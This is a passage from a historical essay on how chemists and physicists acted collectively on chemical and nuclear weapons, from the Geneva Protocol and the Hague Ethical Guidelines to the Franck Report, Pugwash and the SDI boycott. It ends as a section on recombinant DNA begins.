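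Soon after the Geneva conference, more than a thousand members of the American Chemical Society met in Los Angeles and passed resolutions calling the ban a menace to humanity and to the safety of the United States. The society then lobbied senators with three main arguments.

The first argument was that a ban would not work, because "all history shows that any effective weapon available will be used". Recent history supported this, since within a year of going to war in 1914 the great powers had broken earlier promises not to use poison. But it was a poor prediction of the Second World War. Germany made large stocks of the nerve agents tabun and sarin from 1940 onwards but never used them in battle, and the Allies did not use gas either. Fear of retaliation may explain this better than the Geneva Protocol does, since Italy had ratified the Protocol and still used mustard gas in Ethiopia in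 the 1930s.

Chemists also argued that gas was humane. Benedict Crowell, who had run American munitions production during the war, reported that only 3 or 4 per cent of gas casualties died once armies had masks and other protection. Members of the society concluded that a ban would mean going back to butchery with shells and bullets. However, civilians in a bombed city would have no masks, and in the 1920s little was known about the lasting effects of gas, such as the cancer that mustard gas can cause years later.

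The third argument was about preparedness. Chemists feared that the government would stop paying for research on a weapon it had promised not to use, and they were probably right. They also feared that without this research the country would be defenceless against enemies who broke their word.

The American chemists who defended gas weapons also had self-interested reasons to do so. At least 500 members of the American Chemical Society had served in the Chemical Warfare Service, which was fighting for its survival in peacetime. Charles Parsons, the society's executive secretary, had been chief chemist of the Bureau of Mines, where the American gas programme began. The war had also brought chemists public recognition and close ties to the army and industry. None of this proves that they were insincere. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who did not stand to gain from American funding,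 defended gas in print on similar grounds.

When the Protocol reached the Senate floor in December 1926, a senator from Louisiana championed the society's case and hoped to see the treaty "buried so deep it would never appear before us again". After three days the State Department withdrew the treaty without a vote. It is hard to say how much the chemists contributed to this outcome. A treaty history published by NTI, a non-profit organisation concerned with weapons of mass destruction, blames lobbying by the Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry. A dozen veterans' organisations also sent petitions. The government weakened its own case by letting almost 18 months pass between signature and debate, which gave opponents time to organise, and by never securing the public backing of the War and Navy Departments.

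Kourany's comparison of scientists with a trade union fits this campaign well, though not in the way she intended. Unions protect their members' work, and so did the American Chemical Society. A discipline that learns to act together may do so in its own interest. Members who disagreed with the campaign could at least say so in the society's council and at its annual meeting.

### The society changes its position

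The United States did not join the Protocol for almost fifty years. In 1967 about 5,000 American scientists petitioned President Lyndon Johnson to stop using tear gas and crop-killing herbicides as weapons in Vietnam, and to review the country's policy on chemical and biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, helped organise the petition. The signatories came from many disciplines and spoke only for themselves.

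In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and the first use of lethal or incapacitating chemicals, and announced that he would resubmit the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. The American Chemical Society dropped its opposition to the Protocol in September 1970, when its board and council passed a resolution that mentioned Nixon's request for ratification. The society also accepted the government's reservation, which let American forces keep using herbicides and tear gas.

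On 10 December 1974 the society's president testified at a Senate hearing on the Protocol, then sent a letter in which the American Chemical Society (1974) commended the government's policy. The Senate consented six days after the hearing, according to FAS's *Geneva Protocol*, and President Gerald Ford ratified the treaty in January 1975. The society had once opposed the treaty despite a US president's support for it, and changed its position only after a later president had made it safe to do so.

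### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Protocol did nothing to stop countries from stockpiling chemical weapons, and several did so during the Cold War. According to the official account, some of the worst agents came out of civilian research. Chemists at the German company IG Farben found tabun and sarin in the late 1930s while looking for insecticides, and chemists at the British company ICI found another family of nerve agents, the V-agents, in 1952 while looking for pesticides.

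The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, forbids its members to develop, produce, store, transfer or use chemical weapons. It deals with dual use by defining a weapon mainly by its purpose, so members may use chlorine to treat water but not to fill bombs. Members must declare certain chemicals and facilities and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention has 193 member countries, according to OPCW's *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* (2025).

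Governments negotiated the Convention, but they needed people who understood chemistry. Julian Perry Robinson, a British arms-control scholar trained as a chemist, worked with Meselson for years to bring diplomats and scientists together and to defend the definition of chemical weapons by purpose. Chemical companies helped design inspections that would not expose their trade secrets. Advisers and firms did this work, and the chemical profession never decided as a body to bring the treaty about.

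Schummer objects that the Convention still allows research. A country may keep up to a tonne of the most toxic agents for medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and Schummer calculates that this much of the V-agent VX could in theory kill almost a billion people. In 2015 eighty countries declared production or research facilities, 23 of them for the most toxic class. Some of this research is needed to test antidotes and detectors, and developing a weapon is illegal whatever the quantity. But Schummer is right that protection is hard to separate from attack. In the First World War, good masks allowed troops to advance into ground that their own side had just poisoned.

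### The Hague Ethical Guidelines

In November 2014 Germany proposed ethical guidelines for chemists, and the member countries of the Chemical Weapons Convention endorsed the idea the next month. According to OPCW's *Hague Ethical Guidelines 2nd Workshop Report*, the countries immediately handed the project over to scientists and industry. More than 30 chemists from over 20 countries drafted the text at two workshops in 2015; the industry association ICCA reports 39 people from 29 countries. The resulting Hague Ethical Guidelines have nine elements.

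- Core element. Achievements in chemistry should benefit humankind and protect the environment.
- Sustainability. Chemists have a special responsibility to promote sustainable development.
- Education. Teachers, companies and civil society should together give people in chemistry the knowledge they need to act responsibly.
- Awareness and engagement. Teachers, chemists and policymakers should know that some chemicals can serve as weapons or as ingredients for them, and should work to prevent this.
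- Ethics. Education, research and innovation must respect fundamental rights and meet high ethical standards.
- Safety and security. Chemists should maintain a strong culture of safety, health and security.
- Accountability. Chemists should guard materials and equipment against theft and diversion, know the relevant laws, and report misuse to the authorities.
- Oversight. Supervisors should also make sure that the people under them do not use chemicals or facilities for harmful purposes.
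- Exchange of information. Chemists should share knowledge that serves peaceful purposes.

Most of these principles are so general that it is hard to imagine a chemist who disagrees. Accountability is the most demanding, since it includes a duty to report. But a chemist in a secret government weapons programme would have to report the programme to the authorities that run it.

OPCW's *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* describes the guidelines as elements for ethical codes and points for discussion. They have no members who have agreed to follow them, no monitoring of chemists and no penalties, and were never meant to. Large organisations have endorsed them, including the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which represents chemists worldwide. In January 2022, the OPCW (2022) announced that a trade association for more than 1,300 chemical distributors had also endorsed them.

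The Global Chemists' Code of Ethics was the first international code to build on the guidelines. Thirty scientists from 18 countries wrote it in Kuala Lumpur in 2016, at a workshop that the US State Department paid for and, as the OPCW (2016) reported, the American Chemical Society organised. Chemistry World reported that chemists in five countries had given their views on what it should cover. The code is more practical than the guidelines, with advice on research, publishing, safety and security that a laboratory or national society could adopt. Like the guidelines, it has no penalties, whereas some engineering societies can expel members who break their codes.

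It is hard to find evidence that either document has changed what chemists learn or do. Endorsements, leaflets and workshops show only that organisations approve of the principles. To show an effect, researchers would have to compare chemistry courses before and after 2015, or find out whether chemists now report suspicious orders and requests more often. Even good results would leave out the chemists who matter most. Those who made sarin for the Syrian government, for example, worked for a state and were unlikely to consult a code. According to Schummer, the German Chemical Society's code was in 2018 the only one from a chemical society to mention chemical weapons, and it condemned producing them but not researching them.

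The OPCW has since turned to artificial intelligence, which could help someone find a toxic molecule or plan how to make it, but could also help inspectors. After a conference with Morocco in October 2024, it set up a working group that began work on 1 January 2025, according to the OPCW (2025). The group had 15 experts, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a campaign group. They divided into four subgroups, and slides from the OPCW (2026) list their topics as prediction, synthesis and production; the reliability and protection of data; combining data from different sources; and simulation and training. The group was also to consider signs of misuse. Its report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March 2026. A treaty organisation with a mandate and staff is thus watching for new dangers on behalf of chemists, much as Rolin's lifeguard does for bathers.

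### The four questions

Chemists who worked on poison gas in 1915 knew enough to be held responsible for it. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 had already banned poison and shells that spread asphyxiating gas, so governments had foreseen the weapon years before Ypres. Haber left the legal question to the army's commander. He also understood that the enemy would copy each new poison, and in 1917 he told General Ludendorff that mustard gas made sense only if Germany could win within a year. The French were making it by the summer of 1918. It would be unfair to judge earlier chemists the same way. Victor Meyer, who described mustard gas in 1886, could hardly have foreseen Ypres. He tested it on rabbits until it began to harm the observers, and it then remained in the textbooks for about thirty years.

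A few eminent chemists led the work on chemical weapons in wartime Germany, and the American Chemical Society could act for a large part of the profession in the United States, but nobody could act for chemists everywhere. IUPAC, founded in 1919, might have tried, but its first president, Charles Moureu, had headed France's offensive gas research, and its second, William Pope, had been knighted in Britain for work on chemical warfare.

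Chemists sacrificed little for anything they did as a profession. Supporting gas warfare brought them money and standing, and the later resolutions and guidelines took a few meetings. Dissent had worse consequences, as Staudinger found. Haber received the Nobel Prize for ammonia synthesis in 1919, and in the 1920s he could travel abroad as an ambassador of German science. According to *Haber at 150* (2019), lasting criticism of him began only in 1968.

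Much has changed since 1915. The United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it in 2023. Most of the credit belongs to the treaties, which are backed by inspectors and deadlines. The profession's largest society delayed the first treaty in the country with the world's biggest chemical industry, and the ethical guidelines came 18 years after the second treaty took effect, at a government's suggestion. The best evidence that scientists influenced policy is the 1967 petition, which came before Nixon changed US policy. Its signatories acted without waiting for any scientific society to agree.

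## Physicists and nuclear weapons, 1939 to today

In 1939 no physics society could tell physicists what to publish. When the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wanted to keep a discovery from Nazi Germany, he had to persuade laboratories one at a time by letter and telegram, and he nearly succeeded. Over the next fifty years physicists also tried dissenting from inside the bomb project, campaigning politically and refusing to work on weapons.

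### Keeping fission secret

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons can split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. If each fission releases enough neutrons to split further nuclei, the result is a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb. One neutron per fission would be too few, since some escape or are absorbed without causing another fission, but the average is about 2.5.

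Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought, correctly, that the versions of a chain reaction he had in mind at the time would not work, and they suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

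In January 1939 Szilard raised the matter with Enrico Fermi at Columbia University in New York. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was also studying fission, and said that a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later and did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

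The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, then pressed to hold the papers back. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait.

Szilard's friends now proposed a general scheme. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr, who doubted that a bomb was possible, agreed to write to his institute in Copenhagen. A rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and so, in effect,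 did the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important physics paper in the United States. Only the French had not yet agreed.

By 7 April, Joliot-Curie's group had refused to withhold publication. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. The group also wanted money to develop nuclear power, which would be harder to get if somebody else published first, and they doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of German hands. An American press release had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already found the neutrons, so it looked as if the secret was out. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact when, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting it. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have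 been more convincing.

The Columbia group then released its own papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Within weeks physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Szilard's group had come close to what Fleisher and Šešelja call a mobilised group, but it failed as Hindriks's three hikers fail when one won't give up any water. Once Joliot-Curie had refused, the others thought their own restraint would achieve nothing. It seems unfair to put all the blame on him. He expected a bomb to need tons of natural uranium, since nobody had yet seriously considered separating out the rare isotope uranium-235. On that assumption, he was right that bombs were a distant prospect. Fermi had the standing to make the plan credible in Paris but did not use it. Smyth explains in *Atomic Energy for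 Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of 1945, that refugees had to take the lead because American-born nuclear physicists were so unused to the idea of military applications that they hardly realised what needed doing.

### The American arrangement of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to impose secrecy. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who held back papers, because they would be giving up a chance to build their reputations. In April 1940 an admiral attending one of the committee's meetings replied that the scientists could censor themselves.

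Szilard had already withheld a paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them down inside a reactor. Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who had allowed the 1939 papers to be published, now asked Fermi to withhold it, and Fermi did. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. This was plutonium, which was used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication too.

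In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley on the first step towards plutonium. The two physicists who wrote it had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, to organise a more reliable system for screening papers. Breit chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council and wrote, on his own initiative, to the editors of scientific journals, who agreed to send him any paper on fission before printing it. The subcommittee circulated each paper by post, released the harmless ones and held back the rest, which it promised to publish eventually with their original dates. Within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, with no help from the government and 18 months before the United States entered the war.

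The carbon figure may have mattered most. German physicists measured it themselves, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons for use in a reactor, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart says that publishing the American figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. His caution is appropriate, because even with a working reactor Germany would have needed an enormous industrial effort to build a bomb.

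The scheme to withhold fission research from publication worked in 1940 because one journal published most of the relevant papers and almost everyone who wrote them feared Hitler. It was also meant to keep the bomb from Germany, and nobody involved was trying to prevent its development. In the summer of 1939, Leo Szilard had enlisted Albert Einstein to alert President Franklin Roosevelt that such a weapon was possible.

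### Dissent inside the Manhattan Project

By the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, physicists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, had finished most of their own work and had time to think about what would follow. On 2 June, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Arthur Compton briefed the staff on a government committee's discussions of atomic policy. On 11 June, a committee of seven Chicago scientists under James Franck, who had worked on poison gas with Fritz Haber in the First World War, completed a report for the Secretary of War.

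In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues claimed no authority on politics, but felt obliged to make suggestions because they were among a few people who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They thought they could not disclaim direct responsibility for how others used their discoveries, as earlier scientists could, because the danger was much greater and science could offer no defence against it.

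Their argument about an arms race went roughly as follows.

1. Secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most. The basic facts were common knowledge, and Soviet physicists were able to retrace the American work.
2. The United States could not monopolise uranium, because the Soviet Union was so large that it almost certainly had some.
3. Having more bombs than an enemy would not bring safety, since nuclear weapons favour whoever strikes first. An attacker with ten tons of nuclear explosive could destroy 500 square miles of cities.
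4. Only an international agreement could therefore prevent disaster, and it would require trust.
5. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy that trust. It would be better to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of many countries in a desert or on a barren island.

The Franck Report also addressed readers who thought an international agreement was hopeless. It argued that without one, the arms race would begin the morning after the world first saw the bomb, so the United States should delay revealing it and use the time to extend its lead.

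The Franck Report's forecasts were good. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. But the report's reasoning supports demonstrating the bomb only if an international agreement is possible. If an agreement is impossible, a demonstration is a mistake because it starts the arms race. The argument against a demonstration also assumed that the Soviet Union was still guessing about the American work, but it had spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

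The government asked four senior physicists, Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, for their opinion. Ptak (2008) quotes their answer: "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war.

In July, Compton had Farrington Daniels, director of the Chicago laboratory, ask its scientists which of five procedures they preferred. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes, from about two thirds of the academic staff in the divisions he polled.

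| Procedure | Votes | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would most effectively bring a prompt surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15 |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46 |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26 |
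| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11 |
| Keep everything as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2 |

Both sides could claim that the results supported them. The first three rows add up to 87 per cent who would accept full military use at some point, and the last four add up to 85 per cent who did not want to begin with it. The most popular option was also the vaguest, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean anything from an explosion over an empty bay to the destruction of a naval base and everyone in it.

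Szilard, meanwhile, was collecting signatures for a petition on the use of the bomb. In a covering letter to colleagues elsewhere in the project, he pointed out that people condemned ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and that scientists who kept silent about the bomb would have less excuse (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, was dated 17 July and had 70 signatures. It was milder than its reputation, asking the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed peace terms and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities first. Many signers were junior chemists, biologists and research assistants, so the petition reflected dissent within a laboratory more than among physicists.

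General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had the petition classified and made sure the president did not see it, according to WGBH. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the lists were used to punish the signers.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat had already left. A Pole who came to Los Alamos with the British team, he had joined because he thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up their project, Rotblat asked to go home. The head of intelligence produced a thick file accusing him of spying, admitted that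 it was worthless, and still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

Rotblat asked others why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the calculations would prove right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these scientists were a minority with a conscience, and that most were content to leave the decision to others. He wrote this forty years later, so it is weak evidence of how many scientists held each view. His departure did not slow the project, and because he was ordered to keep quiet, it could not persuade anyone else to leave. On Hindriks's account, staying and talking to colleagues might have been a better way to fulfil a duty to join forces, though military security at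 the laboratory left little chance of that working either.

### Guilt, and the right to decide

Szilard also sent his petition to Teller at Los Alamos. Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*, declined to help. He wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience and had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He doubted that anyone could outlaw a single weapon, and thought that using it in combat might help by convincing people that the next war would be fatal. He mainly argued that the "accident" of having made the bomb did not entitle physicists to a say in its use. That responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, and the scientists' only task was to give them the facts.

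Teller's argument is a good one against letting physicists decide, but Szilard and Franck wanted only to advise an elected government, as any citizen may. It was also premature. In July 1945 the public knew nothing about the bomb, so leaving the matter to the people meant leaving it to the few officials who did know. Teller did not keep to his principle in later life, when he campaigned for the hydrogen bomb and missile defence. He also sometimes said that he had opposed the bombing of Hiroshima, and *Martian Perspectives* (2012) contrasts that claim with this letter.

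Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, seemed to accept the guilt that Teller thought nothing could relieve. In a lecture at MIT in November 1947, he said that physicists had "known sin" and could not lose that knowledge. Lawrence retorted that physics had never caused him to know sin. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had also worked on the bomb, is supposed to have said that people sometimes confess to a sin to take credit for it. Freeman Dyson, who got to know many of the Los Alamos physicists after the war, thought their sin was having enjoyed the work. His view fits what Teller wrote about himself and what Rotblat heard from colleagues.

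Taken literally, Oppenheimer's remark means that all physicists were to blame, even those who spent the war studying stars. None of the theories of collective responsibility discussed earlier would support that. Dyson's version is easier to defend because it concerns what particular people did. But Oppenheimer may have been talking mainly about knowledge. After Hiroshima, no physicist could claim not to know what physics might lead to, and this would give even the astronomers a forward-looking responsibility they did not have in 1938.

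### Scientists in politics

After the war, many project scientists took up a cause that Teller did approve of, informing the public. In late 1945, groups from the laboratories combined to form the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists and still exists. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, helped start the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945 and edited it until his death in 1973.

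The federation's first fight was over who would control atomic energy in the United States. In October 1945 the War Department supported a bill that would have allowed serving officers to run the new atomic agency and made scientists liable to long prison terms for breaching secrecy. Physicists went to Washington, explained fission to congressmen and journalists, and backed a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon that put civilians in charge. President Harry Truman signed an amended version of McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946. This was a victory for physicists with almost no lobbying experience, although Truman had also turned against the first bill. But the act kept strict secrecy and gave the military a formal liaison committee, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission spent much of its budget on weapons. The American stockpile grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to about 300 in 1950.

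The federation also wanted international control of atomic energy. A 1946 State Department report, to which Oppenheimer contributed, proposed creating an international authority to develop atomic energy and disposing of all bombs once a system of control was in place, but the United Nations could not agree on the plan. In Britain, Rotblat helped to found a similar group, the Atomic Scientists' Association. According to his article *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Physics Today, 2001), when the British government decided to build its own bomb, vice-presidents with close ties to the establishment blocked nearly every statement against nuclear weapons, and the association dissolved in 1959.

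By the mid-1950s both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. The philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted a warning to governments and the public, and Einstein signed it days before he died. Russell read out the warning, known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, in London on 9 July 1955. It asked people to set aside their politics and think of themselves as members of a species in danger of extinction, and it called on scientists to meet. Its eleven signatories included Joliot-Curie, who had refused to keep fission secret, and Bridgman, who had once wanted to exempt scientists from such concerns.

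Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union and China, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had offered them a house. About 70 per cent were physicists. The organisers feared a quarrel, but the participants broadly agreed, and the Pugwash Conferences have continued since, mostly as private meetings. Pugwash has no written constitution, and participants speak only for themselves. It barely counts as a group by the criteria of French or Collins, but this looseness was useful because a Soviet physicist could say things in private that no official delegate could.

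Each side in the Cold War tried to use the Pugwash conferences. In 1960 the leader of the Soviet group, Alexander Topchiev, formally asked Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed this as propaganda and won, and Topchiev then thanked him privately. Rotblat presents limited agreements such as the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as the kind of thing Pugwash worked for. It is hard to know how much difference the meetings made, because the Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both governments and fallout had made testing unpopular. The most plausible case for Pugwash is that negotiators on both sides had already heard the technical arguments from people they trusted. Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

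### Refusal: Göttingen and Star Wars

In April 1957 West German chancellor Konrad Adenauer described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery. Eighteen of the country's leading nuclear scientists, among them Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, replied in a public declaration from Göttingen that a single tactical weapon could be as destructive as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. They asked their country to renounce nuclear weapons of every kind, and said that none of them would take part in making, testing or using one.

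West Germany had so few senior nuclear physicists that the 18 signatories of the Göttingen Declaration could credibly threaten to delay a bomb. But the country had promised its allies in 1954 not to build one, so nobody had asked the signatories to do the work they refused. The declaration contributed to a large protest movement but did not change the policy they objected to. In March 1958, parliament voted to equip the army with weapons that could carry American nuclear warheads.

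In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles, which became a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". In the spring of 1985 its managers began recruiting university scientists for funded research. They received about 3,000 enquiries and described the response as overwhelming. This annoyed physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois, who drafted a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as quoted by the American Physical Society (APS).

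The pledge was meant to withhold scientists' endorsement as well as their labour. David Mermin of Cornell told Physics Today in 1985 that Congress would take every application for funding as a sign that scientists believed in the scheme, whatever disclaimers came with it. A public refusal could therefore influence people even if somebody else took the money, which partly answers the objection that one scientist's refusal makes no difference.

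Many physicists signed the pledge to boycott SDI research. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty signed, according to Physics Today (1985), and at Princeton, 42 of 56 physicists did, according to *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that by 13 May 1986 the organisers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, with majorities in 59 physics departments. A similar pledge circulated in at least 30 science departments in Britain, and 545 of 1,051 scientists had signed it by November 1986, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*.

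Because a petition counts only people who want to sign it, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a proposed missile shield, paid a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Those interviewed opposed deploying such a shield by 62 per cent to 23 but supported basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21. Many physicists who opposed deployment therefore did not object to the research that signers of the anti-SDI pledge boycotted.

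Some critics of SDI also disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina expressed deep doubts about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about pressing colleagues to turn down funds. His worry is fair in a department where most senior professors have signed and a junior one needs a grant. Scientists also faced pressure from the other side. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told a Senate committee that he was not much interested in paying for research, even basic research, by people who publicly rejected the Defense Department's aims.

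The boycott probably did not deprive SDI of much expertise. The programme's spokesman replied that very little of its research was basic, and that only a small percentage of engineers and technical staff had signed. Many engineers at Cornell were interested in contracts. Staff at government and industrial laboratories did not take the pledge, because for some it would have meant promising to resign. They sent Congress a letter of concern instead.

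The boycott may have done more to weaken SDI's credibility. Congress cut the 1987 request from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, according to Scribner's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, and the 1988 request from $5.8 billion to $3.9 billion, according to Time's *Star Wars Hollow Promise*. Time attributed much of the disbelief in Congress to technical doubts. Scribner credited studies by respected experts, and added that members were angry about the government's reinterpretation of the 1972 treaty on missile defence. One such study, by the APS itself, challenged several of the programme's basic assumptions, according to Gwynne's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*. Nobody has separated the effect of the pledge from that of these studies. Spending still rose despite the cuts. *Discursive Choices*, Rebecca Slayton's main scholarly history of the boycott, treats it as a social movement against the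 way universities did military research, and examines how its members moved between speaking as experts and as citizens.

### Physicists' organisations in 2025 and 2026

Physicists' groups still study nuclear weapons, warn of their dangers and lobby for limits on them. In early 2025, soon after President Donald Trump ordered a national missile shield, later named Golden Dome, an American Physical Society (APS) panel found that even a small North Korean missile attack would be hard to stop reliably. The Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction, which began as an APS project, recruits physicists to press Congress for arms control. In July 2025, eighty years after the first nuclear test, Nobel laureates and nuclear experts met in Chicago and issued a declaration on preventing nuclear war, and in November Pugwash met in Hiroshima. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday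 Clock, a symbol of how close its experts think the world is to catastrophe, to 89 seconds to midnight in January 2025 and to 85 a year later. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

None of these groups is organising a refusal to work on nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design them, still recruit physicists.

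### The four questions

Physicists saw the danger of nuclear weapons unusually early. Szilard foresaw it in 1933, and by April 1939 every leading laboratory in the field had heard the argument that a bomb might be possible. Most physicists still thought a bomb unlikely until calculations in 1940 showed how little uranium-235 it would need. The Chicago scientists predicted the nuclear arms race before the first bomb test. Documents from the time, not just later recollections, support this account.

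In 1939 a few laboratory heads and one editor were in a position to act for the whole field, and they did so in 1940. By 1943 the army controlled the research and decided who could talk to whom. After the war physicists had several organisations, but governments no longer needed the whole profession's cooperation, only enough people to staff the weapons laboratories.

The physicists' personal sacrifices varied. A young physicist who withheld a paper in 1940 could lose a reputation, and Rotblat gave up nuclear research for medical physics. Signers of the 1945 petition risked their jobs. The Göttingen signatories lost only the government's goodwill. Some signers of the SDI pledge gave up a grant, but most of its support came from university scientists who could choose their funders.

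Physicists had considerable influence on policy. They helped put atomic energy under civilian control, kept a channel open between the superpowers, and gave Congress reasons to doubt SDI. There is less evidence that they influenced which weapons governments built. Secrecy may have slowed German reactor research, but not the American bomb. Neither the Franck Report nor the petition prevented the bomb's use, and the United States developed the hydrogen bomb although Oppenheimer and other government advisers had recommended against it in 1949. Even SDI's retreat from its most exotic weapons had a technical cause. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* notes that by the end of 1986 the X-ray laser and most other beam weapons had moved further from a usable design, and the programme was turning to interceptor missiles. The world's nuclear stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads that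 year and has since fallen to about 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended.

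## Biologists and recombinant DNA: the Asilomar conference and its successors

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. If they put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it whenever it divides and may also make the substance that the added genes code for, such as human insulin. In July 1974 the leading users of the technique asked biologists everywhere to postpone some of the experiments it had made possible. This was a bigger request than Szilard's in 1939, when he failed to persuade physicists to delay publishing their papers, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

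### The halt of 1974

The first arguments about the danger of recombinant DNA concerned the work of Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. Berg was joining DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He presented this research at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, and about eighty people then sat up until midnight over beer, discussing what genetic engineering might lead to (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*).

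Robert Pollack, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor, worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had not planned to put the new molecules into bacteria, but he stopped anyway because he could not be certain his staff were safe. He also knew that many of the people now handling viruses were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions.

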